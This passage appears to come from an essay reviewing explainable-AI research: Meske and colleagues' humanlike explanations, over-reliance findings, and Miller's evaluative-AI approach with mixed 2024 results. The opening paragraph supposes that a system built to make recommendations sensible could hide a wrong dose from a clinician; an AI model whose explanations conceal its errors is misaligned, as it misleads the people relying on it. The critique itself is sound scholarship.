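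The proposed question also assumes that the recommendation makes sense. If the dose is wrong, a clinician needs to find out, and a system built to make recommendations sensible to her may be good at hiding the error. The requirement of truth should prevent this, but Meske and colleagues offer design principles and mock-ups and do not test whether language models can meet it. They also cite research in which verbal explanations led people to rely on AI more than numerical ones did, with a risk of over-reliance. If so, a more human explanation can be easier to accept without serving its users better.

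### Miller's later position

By 2023, Miller argued that AI tools should often give people evidence for and against their own hypotheses instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. He now described contrastive explanation as a way to persuade people to accept the machine's answer, since it gives reasons for that answer and against the alternatives.

He still based his design proposal on how people think, but he started from how they make decisions. Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to narrow down the options and then examine them one by one, and that good decision makers look for evidence on both sides. A tool that fits this process won't necessarily improve decisions, and the first experiments had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI with such a tool than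 with recommendations, although they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

Miller intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. It might suit a loan officer with a difficult case. It doesn't replace explanations for the applicant. Once the bank has refused her, she has no hypothesis to weigh, but she still wants to know why.
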